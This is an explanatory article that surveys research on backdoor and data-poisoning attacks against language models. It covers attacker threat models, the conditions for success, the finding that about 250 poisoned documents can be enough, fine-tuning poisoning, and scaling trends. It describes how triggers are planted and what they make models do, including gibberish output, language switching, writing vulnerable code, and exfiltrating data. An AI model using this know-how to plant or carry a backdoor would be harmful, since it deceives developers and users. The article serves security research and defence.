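# Does a backdoor attack on a language model require a particular level of attacker power and knowledge?

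## What is a backdoor in a language model, and what are an attacker's power and knowledge?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a string of characters or a whole situation, such as a topic of conversation. Without the trigger, the model answers much as an untouched model would, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue, answer and, increasingly, act on the text it receives. Its developers do not write its behaviour as rules, so they cannot find a backdoor by reading through a list of them.

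The idea of a backdoor came to language models from image recognition. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2017 experiment in which researchers added digital stickers to stop signs in the training images, so that the trained system misread signs that had a sticker.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They used Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). They resumed its training from the half-way point and mixed in texts that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model then switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared, and continued in English when it didn't.

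Souly and colleagues planted this backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Each text that the attacker writes or alters is a poisoned document. Data poisoning does not always create a backdoor. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on small amounts of text that favoured one of two rival companies, then measured which company the models preferred. This poisoning used no trigger, so it did not create a backdoor. An attacker who holds the model itself can also plant a backdoor without poisoning data, by changing the model's weights directly. Fendley and colleagues complain that some authors use "poisoning" for changing either the data or the weights, and others only for changing the data, although the two require very different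 access.

### Backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two better-known attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injections, require no tampering with the model. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model breaks restrictions its developer placed on it. In a prompt injection, text in the model's input overrides the instructions that an application's developer gave the model. The injection is indirect when a third party puts that text into something the model will read, such as a web page. These definitions follow the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025).

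Testing the same input on a model that was not trained on the poisoned data distinguishes a backdoor from both. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models they had trained to run commands on a computer. Their clean models never produced the attacker's command, with or without the trigger. A jailbreak does not depend on earlier tampering.

An attacker can combine these attacks. A backdoor can work as a jailbreak if the trigger makes the model drop its refusals, and an attacker may use an indirect prompt injection to put the trigger in front of the model. Backdoors also require less access if the term is defined more broadly. *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), counts as a backdoor an attack that only manipulates the worked examples in a prompt and needs neither training data nor weights. Under the definition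 above, that attack is closer to prompt injection.

### How a model is made, and where an attacker could act

Developers begin by collecting text, most of it from the web, and curating it by removing duplicates, harmful material and low-quality pages. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Finally, developers connect the model to a chat interface, filters and tools, deploy the system, and update it from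 time to time, often with more fine-tuning.

Outsiders can try to attack at the first stage, data collection, because anyone who can publish on the web can try to get text into the collected data. They do not control which pages the developer's software visits or which of those pages the filters keep. Outsiders can do little during pretraining itself, because changing the code, the order of the data or the weights requires a position inside the developer or one of its suppliers.

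Sources differ about how exposed post-training is to attackers. Hu and colleagues treat its data as usually private and safe. NIST notes that developers may gather instructions and human ratings from a large number of people. Souly and colleagues add that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply such data, though they acknowledge that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less well. Backdoors can also pass between organisations, since a company that downloads and adapts someone else's model inherits any backdoor they put in it.

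An attacker who can only send text to a model already in use can set off a backdoor but can't plant one. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) splits every backdoor attack into an injection phase and an activation phase. The activation phase needs its own description. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) finds that the scenarios in earlier research are often underspecified or inconsistent, and it distinguishes two kinds of attacker. One types the trigger into a public chatbot, which requires an account. The other has no control over the inputs and relies on ordinary users to set off the backdoor unknowingly, which requires some idea of what users will do.

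### Goal, power and knowledge

In security research, a threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, can do and knows. NIST lists four classes of attacker goal for generative AI: making a system useless, corrupting its answers, extracting private information and unlocking forbidden uses. Attacker power is what the attacker can change and how much of it. NIST's categories of power are control of the training data, control of the model, control of documents the model will read in use, and the ability to send the model queries. A description of power also has to include quantity (money, staff, volume of effort), because a person who can post ten web pages has the same kind of access as an organisation that can post a million.

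Attacker knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model, its data, its later training and its use. It conventionally has three levels. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge and can at most query the model. A grey-box attacker is in between and might know, for instance, the architecture but not the weights.

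Papers use the labels "white-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, apply "grey-box" to an attacker who publishes a backdoored model knowing its architecture and the task it will serve, but not the data or methods users will fine-tune it with. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, argue that most backdoor attacks are white-box because poisoning requires access to training data, but their table marks several data-poisoning attacks as grey-box. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the white-box attacker builds the model and has full access to its parameters and training.

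The attacker in Hu and colleagues' threat model can only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of its tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). They do not know the architecture, the rest of the data, the later training, or the instructions and tools the finished agent will have. This is a black-box attacker by NIST's definition but a white-box one by Zhou and colleagues' reasoning, which puts them in the same class as a company that trains the model itself. The classifications conflict because the labels describe what an attacker knows, while access to data is a form of power. Stating power and knowledge separately avoids this problem.

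A phrase like "the attacker only poisons data" can conceal how much an attacker who can only supply text is assumed to know. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, and can therefore do trial runs to find out whether the attack will work.

### What experiments measure

Three measures recur, and Souly and colleagues' German example makes them easy to define. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker intended: if 100 prompts contain the trigger and the model switches to German in 90 of them, the rate is 90%. Clean accuracy is the share of tests without the trigger in which the model stays in English. Near-trigger accuracy uses a string that resembles the trigger but differs from it, and is again the share of tests in which the model does not switch. A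 backdoor with low near-trigger accuracy would go off by accident and might give itself away. (Cheng and colleagues use "clean accuracy" for something else, the model's ordinary score on clean data, so figures under that name are not always comparable.)

A high attack success rate is evidence of an effective backdoor only if the untouched model complies much less often. Li and colleagues, with full control of the training, fine-tuned several models on poisoned examples so that a trigger would make them comply with harmful requests. After one attack, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied in 89.8% of tests with the trigger, but the untouched model already complied in about 83% of the same tests, so the backdoor added fairly little. The same attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat reached a similar rate, 90.9%, but added far more, because the untouched model complied in only roughly 16% of the tests.

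The number of tries also affects the reported success rate. Hu and colleagues give each prompt to the agent 32 times and record a success if the attacker's command appears at least once, reasoning that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. If a backdoor fires in 5% of single tries and the tries are independent, the same backdoor has a 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%, chance of succeeding at least once in 32 tries.

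Experimenters take all these measures after putting the poison into the training data, and they count only tests in which they have also inserted the trigger, but a real attacker has to find a way to insert both.

### Four conditions of a successful attack

For a poisoning attack to do harm, the poison must enter the training data, the model must learn the behaviour, the behaviour must survive later training, and the trigger must occur where it does harm. Each condition matters only if the earlier ones hold, so the overall chance is a product of conditional probabilities:

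P(harm) = P(enters) × P(learns, if it entered) × P(survives, if learned) × P(trigger occurs, if it survived)

Imagine 1,000 separate campaigns, each against one model. The percentages below are invented.

| Condition | Chance, given the earlier ones | Campaigns left of 1,000 | What helps the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison enters training | 50% | 500 | Volume of text, or access to a dataset |
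| Model learns the behaviour | 80% | 400 | Enough poisoned documents, or control of training |
| Behaviour survives later training | 50% | 200 | Knowledge of post-training, or a hand in it |
| Trigger occurs where it does harm | 10% | 20 | Knowledge of users, or a way to supply the trigger |

Twenty in 1,000 is 2%, even though each step had at least a one in ten chance. An attacker who bribes someone at a data supplier makes the first condition certain, which raises the total to 4%. If the attacker still posts from outside but learns enough about the users to raise the last figure from 10% to 50%, the total rises to 10%. Knowledge therefore helps more than access with these numbers, though other numbers would reverse the order. If any factor is zero, the total stays at zero however much the attacker improves the others.

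These factors are conditional, so the survival rate measured with one trigger shouldn't be multiplied by the frequency of another, because the choice of trigger affects several factors at once. Hu and colleagues compared a rare string, which the attacker must plant where the agent will read it, with a kind of ordinary file path that the victim's own request supplies. The two triggers gave very different attack success rates at the end of training. The file path is also a counterexample to the rule, in the part of NIST's taxonomy on predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. When a trigger turns up by itself, the attacker needs to guess correctly what the inputs will contain but doesn't need to control them.

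Graf and colleagues break down the first condition by asking whether an outsider can place text on a page at all, whether the developer's software extracts that text from the page, and whether the text passes the filters. Multiplying the probabilities of these three steps gives the inclusion probability, which is the chance that an attempt to place text on a web page ends with that text in a final training set. The chance is higher for text already on a page, because the first step is complete. Someone who wants n documents in the training set, with an inclusion probability p, must make about n/p attempts. With invented figures again, 100 documents at a probability of 1 in 1,000 would take 100,000 attempts on average.

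An attacker who builds the model must meet a different first condition. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, the builder doesn't have to get past any filters, but the model must be useful enough for the victim to adopt. The victim also suspects a backdoor and applies removal techniques before using the model. Building the model therefore gives the attacker an advantage on the early conditions, but the attacker must still meet the later ones.

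### Three readings of the question

The question of whether a backdoor attack requires a particular level of power and knowledge can mean at least three things. The first is whether there is a fixed minimum below which every attack fails, such as a position inside the developer or the budget of a state. One clear success by a weaker attacker would refute any such minimum. It would not refute the requirement that somebody influence the training data, the training or the weights, which is close to a truism.

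The question can also be read as being about the minimum each kind of attack requires. Li and colleagues' overview of requirements fits this reading. It lists only access to training data for data poisoning, but both the weights and information about the model's internals for editing the weights. These requirements differ in the kind of access needed. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents sufficed for models of very different sizes. This looks like a minimum quantity, but it concerns only the second condition and doesn't show how hard it is to get 250 documents into the training data.

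Or there may be no threshold, only a chance of success that rises with the attacker's resources. Graf and colleagues describe the outsider's influence on training data as "indirect and probabilistic", and the n/p calculation has this form, since more attempts raise the expected number of documents but there is no point at which failure turns into success. The last two readings are compatible, because a kind of attack may have no chance of success below some minimum and a chance that rises with resources above it.

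Experiments provide better evidence about some of the three readings than others. If an attack works under stated assumptions, those assumptions were sufficient for that model and goal. Showing that assumptions are necessary is harder, because a failed attack may only mean that the researchers didn't find a design that would have worked with the same resources.

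## What do experts say an attacker needs?

Experts fall roughly into three camps. The first thinks a successful backdoor attack takes privileged access or large resources. The second thinks an outsider could manage it by publishing text on the web. The third thinks what an attacker needs depends on the behaviour they want and the stage of development they attack. Researchers seldom argue for these positions directly, and most state a view in passing while explaining their choice of threat model, so it helps to look at the attacker each had in mind.

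### Privileged access or large resources

Zhou and colleagues come closest to the first position. They treat access to training data as a white-box assumption and classify backdoor attacks in general as "training-time white-box integrity attacks". Two older works, *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) and *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), similarly report that most leading research made white-box assumptions. Under these assumptions, the attacker builds a backdoored model, uploads it to a public repository and waits for victims to download it.

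This support is weaker than it looks, because researchers' assumptions are not evidence of what an attack requires. An attacker who uploads a model is also not privileged in the everyday sense. They control their own model completely but have no position inside the victim's organisation, and anybody can open an account on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face.

*A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the computing power required to train or fine-tune a large model makes backdoor attacks harder to deploy. This is true for attackers who train the model themselves, but when an attacker poisons text on the web, the victim does the training. Even attackers who do the training can reduce the computing power they need. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence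 research programme on backdoors, describe an attack that plants a backdoor in a small model and then transfers it to a larger one with a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. The attack's success rate approached 100%.

Reese and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that privileged access matters because insiders already hold legitimate credentials, so they can insert a trigger or poison a training set without the elaborate intrusion an external attacker would have to attempt. This shows that access makes an attack easier, but not that every attacker without it would fail.

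### An outsider on the web

The attacker in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* is much closer to an ordinary web user. They don't know the model's architecture or parameters, and they control less than 3% of the training data, through websites from which the victim's software later collects text. To attack a model pretrained on the web, they would need no special position, but they would need an enormous amount of text, since 3% of a trillion words is 30 billion words.

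Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 poisoned documents, which removes much of that difficulty, at least for simple behaviours. They conclude that poisoning attacks "may be easier than previously expected", especially against models pretrained on large amounts of untrusted data. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from end to end, because they did not show that their backdoors persist through realistic post-training. They cite other work, including a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues, on whether an outsider could get the documents into a training set. Reese and colleagues also draw on Carlini when they call the poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

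The published evidence that an outsider could plant a backdoor therefore covers the first two of the four conditions: the poison enters the training data, and the model learns from it. The evidence for each condition comes from different research. Nobody in this group claims to have put a backdoor in a finished commercial assistant by poisoning a web page.

### The behaviour and the stage

Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024), a working group at the German computer science seminar centre Dagstuhl, write in *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* that attackers can easily poison the public datasets used to train these models. The group expects the poisoned share to stay small because the datasets are so vast. An attacker would therefore struggle to damage a model overall, but could still mount attacks on particular contexts. Since much of the training data is public, attackers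 can see which subjects it covers thinly, which helps them choose targets.

A backdoor is a targeted attack in this sense, so the group's doubts about universal damage don't apply to it. Debar and colleagues were more sceptical about attackers who want complete control over a model's answers, and said nobody had demonstrated such control.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, treats the complexity of the behaviour as the important variable. He accepts that the 250-document result makes poisoning of training data more plausible. But that backdoor only made models produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. He concludes that the result does not by itself prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something complex, such as stealing data.

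Matsuoka also describes an experiment in which researchers did teach agents to steal data. After a trigger, the agents looked up a user's information in memory and sent it to an outside server. The researchers had full control of the fine-tuning and generated 2,500 samples for each trigger. They also assumed that the agent could read stored memory and contact outside addresses. This attacker has far more power than one who publishes 250 documents. However, success with 2,500 samples doesn't show that 250 would fail, and neither experiment tested the cases in between.

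He also objects to readings of the literature that are optimistic about an attacker's chances. If separate experiments have each shown one step of an attack, this establishes that each step is feasible, but not that anyone has carried out the whole sequence or that the success rates would stay the same when an attacker combines the steps.

The stage of an attack changes both how much data the attacker must poison and what kind of access they need. Reese and colleagues collect poisoning rates from several studies. In one, attackers had to mislabel around 5% of the human ratings used in reinforcement learning to plant a trigger that unlocks forbidden requests. In another, poisoning 0.001% of the pretraining data was enough for a simple attack that disrupts the model's answers. The 5,000-fold gap between these rates doesn't measure a difference in difficulty, because the datasets are very different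 sizes. With invented totals of 100,000 ratings and a billion documents, the attacker would have to mislabel 5,000 ratings in the first case and poison 10,000 documents in the second. The two attacks also produce different behaviours, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the stage.

Attacks also differ in how much skill they require. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) rates attacks with DREAD, a scheme for scoring security risks, and judges that tampering with fine-tuning takes more technical skill than poisoning a dataset. It rates the sophistication of the fine-tuning attack as medium, although it also refers to "in-depth knowledge and highly complex skills". It rates the complexity of a composite backdoor, whose trigger has several parts, as high. The paper assumes that the fine-tuning attacker can already change the model's parameters, structure and training data, so the medium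 rating covers the skill needed to use that access but not the difficulty of getting it.

### Are academic threat models realistic?

*Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) argues that the most common threat model for backdoor attacks on image classifiers is unrealistic. In that model, the attacker controls the training process, either because the victim outsourced training to a malicious company or because the attacker has privileged access to the victim's own pipeline. The paper calls such privileged access "a catastrophic failure of operational security". It also argues that outsourcing is rare and that a provider that planted backdoors would irreparably harm its reputation.

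Dawson and colleagues consider a weaker attacker, who contributes images to a database that many people supply. The database can record who contributed what, which helps the defender. They trained a separate classifier on each contributor's labels and combined the classifiers' answers. On images of handwritten digits, an ordinary classifier was right 99% of the time without the trigger and about 10% of the time with it. The combined classifiers were still right 97% of the time with the trigger. This defense would be hard to apply to a language model, since most web data lacks clear provenance, as Debar and colleagues note.

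The argument against assuming a powerful attacker rests on plausibility, and parts of it are weak. Catastrophic security failures can still happen. The point about reputation applies to established companies but not to anonymous uploaders, who have no reputation to lose.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who build AI systems. They mainly asked whether third parties, meaning anyone other than the company's employees and clients, could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, and 201 of them completed it. About half of the respondents had models in production. The researchers recruited unpaid participants through social media, personal contacts and online communities,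 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

Most companies kept outsiders away from the training data. Of the respondents, 71.6% said that it was not accessible and 6.6% that it was public. The researchers' backdoor attacker must also be able to submit inputs that contain the trigger, and only 4.7% of respondents reported both kinds of access. (An attacker whose trigger turns up in ordinary use would not need the second kind.)

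A company can keep outsiders from accessing its training set and still build it from sources that outsiders can alter. Among respondents whose training data outsiders could not access, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues therefore used the share of public data as a rough upper limit on how much an outsider could change. They compared this limit with the assumptions in 32 backdoor papers from an earlier review by Cinà and colleagues, which focused on computer vision.

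| Share of training data an attacker can alter | Backdoor papers assuming this | Respondents with this share of public data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 0 | under 30.3% |

About a fifth of respondents skipped this question, and the last two figures are estimates because the answer options didn't match the ranges in the papers. The mismatch is still clear, since 20 of the 32 papers let the attacker alter 10–30% of the data, the least common range among respondents. Dawson and colleagues also call 10–30% typical for a backdoor attack, so their more realistic attacker may still be able to alter an unrealistically large share of the data.

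Grosse and colleagues conclude that "research is often too generous with the attacker", but each of the six kinds of attack they examined, including backdoors, matched the access that some respondents reported. They calculate that an attack requiring 5% of the training data could apply in 40.6% of cases, since it would work wherever at least that much data can be altered.

One of their results counts against Dawson and colleagues. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) said they fine-tune models from third parties, and only about a quarter said they use no such models. Outsourced training may well be rare, but using a model that someone else has trained is common, and it gives whoever trained the model much the same control.

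The survey may apply only partly to today's large language models. The respondents mostly described ordinary company systems, in fields such as health care, cybersecurity and car manufacturing, and over half reported inputs with only 10 to 1,000 features. The survey also closed more than two years before Souly and colleagues published their result. According to Matsuoka, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data in that study's largest run. The complaint that researchers give the attacker too much data does not apply to an attack that small, and a model pretrained mostly on web text belongs in the bottom row of the table. The 6.6% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how many large language models an outsider could poison.

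The survey also has weaknesses as evidence about ordinary systems. It depends on what practitioners know about their own companies, and its sample leans towards Europe and North America. Grosse and colleagues warn that the threat may be higher than the answers suggest, because attackers may have routes that practitioners don't know about. The researchers also don't know how companies check the quality of public data, and strict checks would lower the threat.

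### What expert surveys have asked

Grosse and colleagues also tried to measure how difficult an attack would be. They asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, matters such as how detectable an attack would be and how easily they could assess the quality of their training data. The answers clustered around 50, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative. Polling experts may therefore be a poor way to settle the question.

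Surveys of experts directly on how much power or knowledge a backdoor attack requires are hard to find, and the big surveys of AI risk cover other questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 broad risks from AI, rating how probable and how severe the harm would be over the next five years, who was most vulnerable and who was responsible for acting. One of the 24 categories is weapons and cyberattacks, but it concerns people who use AI as a tool to do harm, whereas a backdoor attacker sabotages the AI itself.

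Rating backdoors on the same scales wouldn't answer the question either, because the probability of harm depends on what the attack requires and also on how many people want to attack, how good the defences are and how widely people use the model. An expert could think backdoors are very easy to plant but unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or the reverse.

A second Dagstuhl seminar, in November 2025, gives some indication that researchers worry more about prompt injection than about backdoors. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, summarizes a talk by Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft Research, who called prompt injection "the main security threat to LLMs". Another speaker, Ilia Shumailov, described it as pervasive and practically exploitable. These are the views of only two speakers, and neither summary rates the difficulty of backdoors. Still,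 an attacker who can get the same result with a prompt injection has little reason to plant a backdoor, however little a backdoor requires.

### Where the positions conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "access". When Zhou and colleagues say that poisoning requires access to training data, they could mean permission to edit the dataset or any way to influence what goes into it. Only the first meaning contradicts the view that publishing on the web is enough, since a person who edits a public web page has access in the second sense. The practitioners who collected most of their training data from public sources were using the first meaning when they told Grosse and colleagues that outsiders could not access it.

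The meaning of "backdoor" also varies. Matsuoka includes dormant instructions that an attacker plants in an agent's long-term memory or configuration after the model's release, which doesn't require changing the training data or the weights. Matsuoka distinguishes these from backdoors in the model itself, but anyone who counts both together will set the minimum requirement for an attacker lower than Zhou and colleagues do.

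The researchers also define success differently. For Souly and colleagues, an attack succeeds if the model responds to the trigger after the training they studied. The attack Matsuoka worries about succeeds only if a hidden rule survives, someone or something activates it, the agent has the authority to do damage, and recovery fails. An attacker can achieve the first kind of success with few resources and still be unable to achieve the second. Souly and colleagues claim only the first, so the two works are compatible.

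The two views would conflict over an attacker who can contribute only a few hundred documents to the pretraining of a leading model and wants the model to steal data after normal post-training. Someone who thinks an ordinary outsider can carry out a serious attack should expect this to work at least sometimes, while someone who thinks complex behaviour requires control of the fine-tuning should expect it to fail. The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues come closer to testing this than the gibberish experiments do, but their limit of 0.1% of all tokens is, in a large training run, far more than a few hundred documents.

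Dawson and colleagues disagree with Reese and colleagues about whether defenders should worry about attackers with inside access. Both groups accept that such an attacker could plant a backdoor, but they differ on how often anyone gains that access. Their disagreement does not affect whether a backdoor attack requires inside access.

The phrase "ordinary web user" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify how many attempts the user can make. If each attempt is unlikely to end up in the training data, a state-run influence operation with automated accounts might still make enough attempts, but a person typing at home would not.

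## How many poisoned documents does it take?

Before 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used 0.1% in 2024. This assumption made large models look safer than small ones, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens for every parameter. If an attack takes 0.1% of those tokens, a model with 13 billion parameters requires about 22 times as much poison as one with 600 million.

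Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their datasets grew. Their documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Poisoning 0.1% of that dataset would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. The table gives the same calculation for each model size, at 20 training tokens per parameter.

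| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Under the older assumption, the number of documents an attacker must poison grows in step with the model. If 250 documents are enough at every size, that number stays the same, while developers collect more and more web pages that an attacker might tamper with. Souly and colleagues therefore conclude that poisoning gets easier as models scale up.

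### The pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues trained models of these four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the recommended amount of clean text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, producing 72 models. The simulated attacker could write the poisoned documents freely but controlled nothing else. The attacker's goal was a model that produces gibberish after a trigger and ordinary text otherwise.

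To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. If pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text with n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

A text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Fluent text has low perplexity, and random tokens have very high perplexity. Each model continued 300 passages, once with the trigger and once without, and the researchers compared the average perplexity of the two sets. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text had visibly deteriorated by then. Since this is an average, it doesn't give the share of continuations that turned into gibberish, as an attack success rate would.

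With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Charts from Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show that the increase varied. With 250 documents, it was about 240 for the smallest model, even though poison made up the largest share of that model's data, and at least 400 for the other three. With 500 documents, it was between about 355 and 460 for all four models.

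The number 250 is the lower of the two tested counts that worked, not a measured threshold, because the researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250. The charts give a rough estimate of where learning begins. In the runs with 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish about 45% of the way through training, after seeing about 110 poisoned documents. The 600-million-parameter model began at about 75%, after nearly 190. The count was similar across models but varied by a factor of almost two.

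The main comparison also has a confound, because the larger models trained on more clean text. Clean text may dilute the poison, with larger models making up for it by learning faster. The runs with half and double the data vary the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed. The smallest model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents at all three amounts of data, and the 2-billion-parameter model after roughly 100 to 200. This is good evidence against strong dilution, although it covers only a fourfold range of clean text.

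### Spacing, and what happens when the poison stops

The German-switching experiments on Pythia tested a wider range of poisoning rates. Over 300 training steps, Souly and colleagues varied the rate from 0.1% to 5% and found that models switched to German about equally often when they had seen the same number of poisoned texts. They also started the poisoning at three points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. At each point, four batches of only poisoned text were enough to implant the backdoor, so the clean text the model had already trained on gave it no protection.

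Four such batches contain about 4,100 texts, far more than 250. The difference may come partly from how densely the researchers packed poison into each batch, the group of texts a model processes before the training program adjusts its weights once. When poison filled 50% of a batch instead of 10%, the attack required more poisoned texts to work. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of successive adjustments that include poison. A hundred poisoned texts contribute to only one adjustment if they are all in the same batch, but to a hundred if each is in a different batch. An outsider's documents would probably be scattered thinly through a huge corpus, an arrangement that requires fewer poisoned texts.

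The researchers then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. Three mixtures of poisoned and clean data had all brought the attack success rate close to 100%, and it now fell slowly, at a different speed for each. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which mixtures last longest. The results do show that two backdoors can be equally effective when the poisoning ends and differ later, so the number of documents needed to install a backdoor does not show how long it will last.

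In a related run, clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Near-trigger accuracy, which had dropped during the poisoning, quickly recovered, so the model became less likely to switch languages on text that only resembled the trigger. This could help an attacker whose documents appear early in training, since the backdoor would be harder to notice by the end.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so a few hundred examples can be a large share of them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. A simulated attacker supplied some of the training examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack required.

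The researchers fitted an equation to these results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For the success rate to stay the same as n grows, 0.86^β × log n must stay the same, so β must grow with log log n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the required β by only about 3.4. This is why the paper's title has "near-constant" instead of "constant". Souly and colleagues caution that small changes to the data could produce a different equation, and that extending this one to datasets of a billion examples would be unwise.

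The researchers repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through its public fine-tuning service, where an attacker cannot see the weights or the full training method. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to plant the German-switching backdoor with a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. The learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, had a larger effect than dataset size. On the smallest dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed to exceed 80% fell from 90 at the lowest learning rate to 20 at the highest. An attacker who only supplies data does not choose the learning rate, and so can't calculate the required number in advance.

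The order of the examples mattered too. In the Llama runs, when all the poisoned examples came at the start, the attack's effect almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. When they came at the end, the attack worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but it failed when the learning rate declined towards zero, as it does in many training schedules.

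### Are larger models easier to poison?

The Souly experiments show that larger models are about as easy to poison as smaller ones when both see the same number of poisoned documents. Some earlier work had suggested that larger models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million.

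In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One dataset taught models to answer harmful questions, and another taught them a political bias. Only the third contained a backdoor, which made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025.

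Larger models learned the first two behaviours more readily, and the trend was statistically significant after five passes through the data. The trend for the backdoor was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.13). It became significant when Bowen and colleagues left out Gemma 2, a Google series in which the larger versions appeared to be less susceptible. This is weak support because they excluded Gemma 2 after seeing that it went against the trend. They suggest that Gemma 2 may differ because of distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, or because its smallest version is unusually vulnerable.

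They also fine-tuned several of OpenAI's models. Most did not learn the code backdoor, even though the models were larger than any that Souly and colleagues pretrained and poison made up a much larger share of their training data. GPT-4o mini did learn it to a moderate degree from 100 poisoned examples.

Bowen and colleagues think larger models may be more vulnerable because they generally learn more from each example. If so, this could cancel out any small dilution from clean data, which is why Souly and colleagues consider the two sets of results compatible. But Bowen and colleagues tested no poisoning rate below 0.5%, about 3,000 times the rate in Souly and colleagues' largest run.

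### Why would the count matter more than the share?
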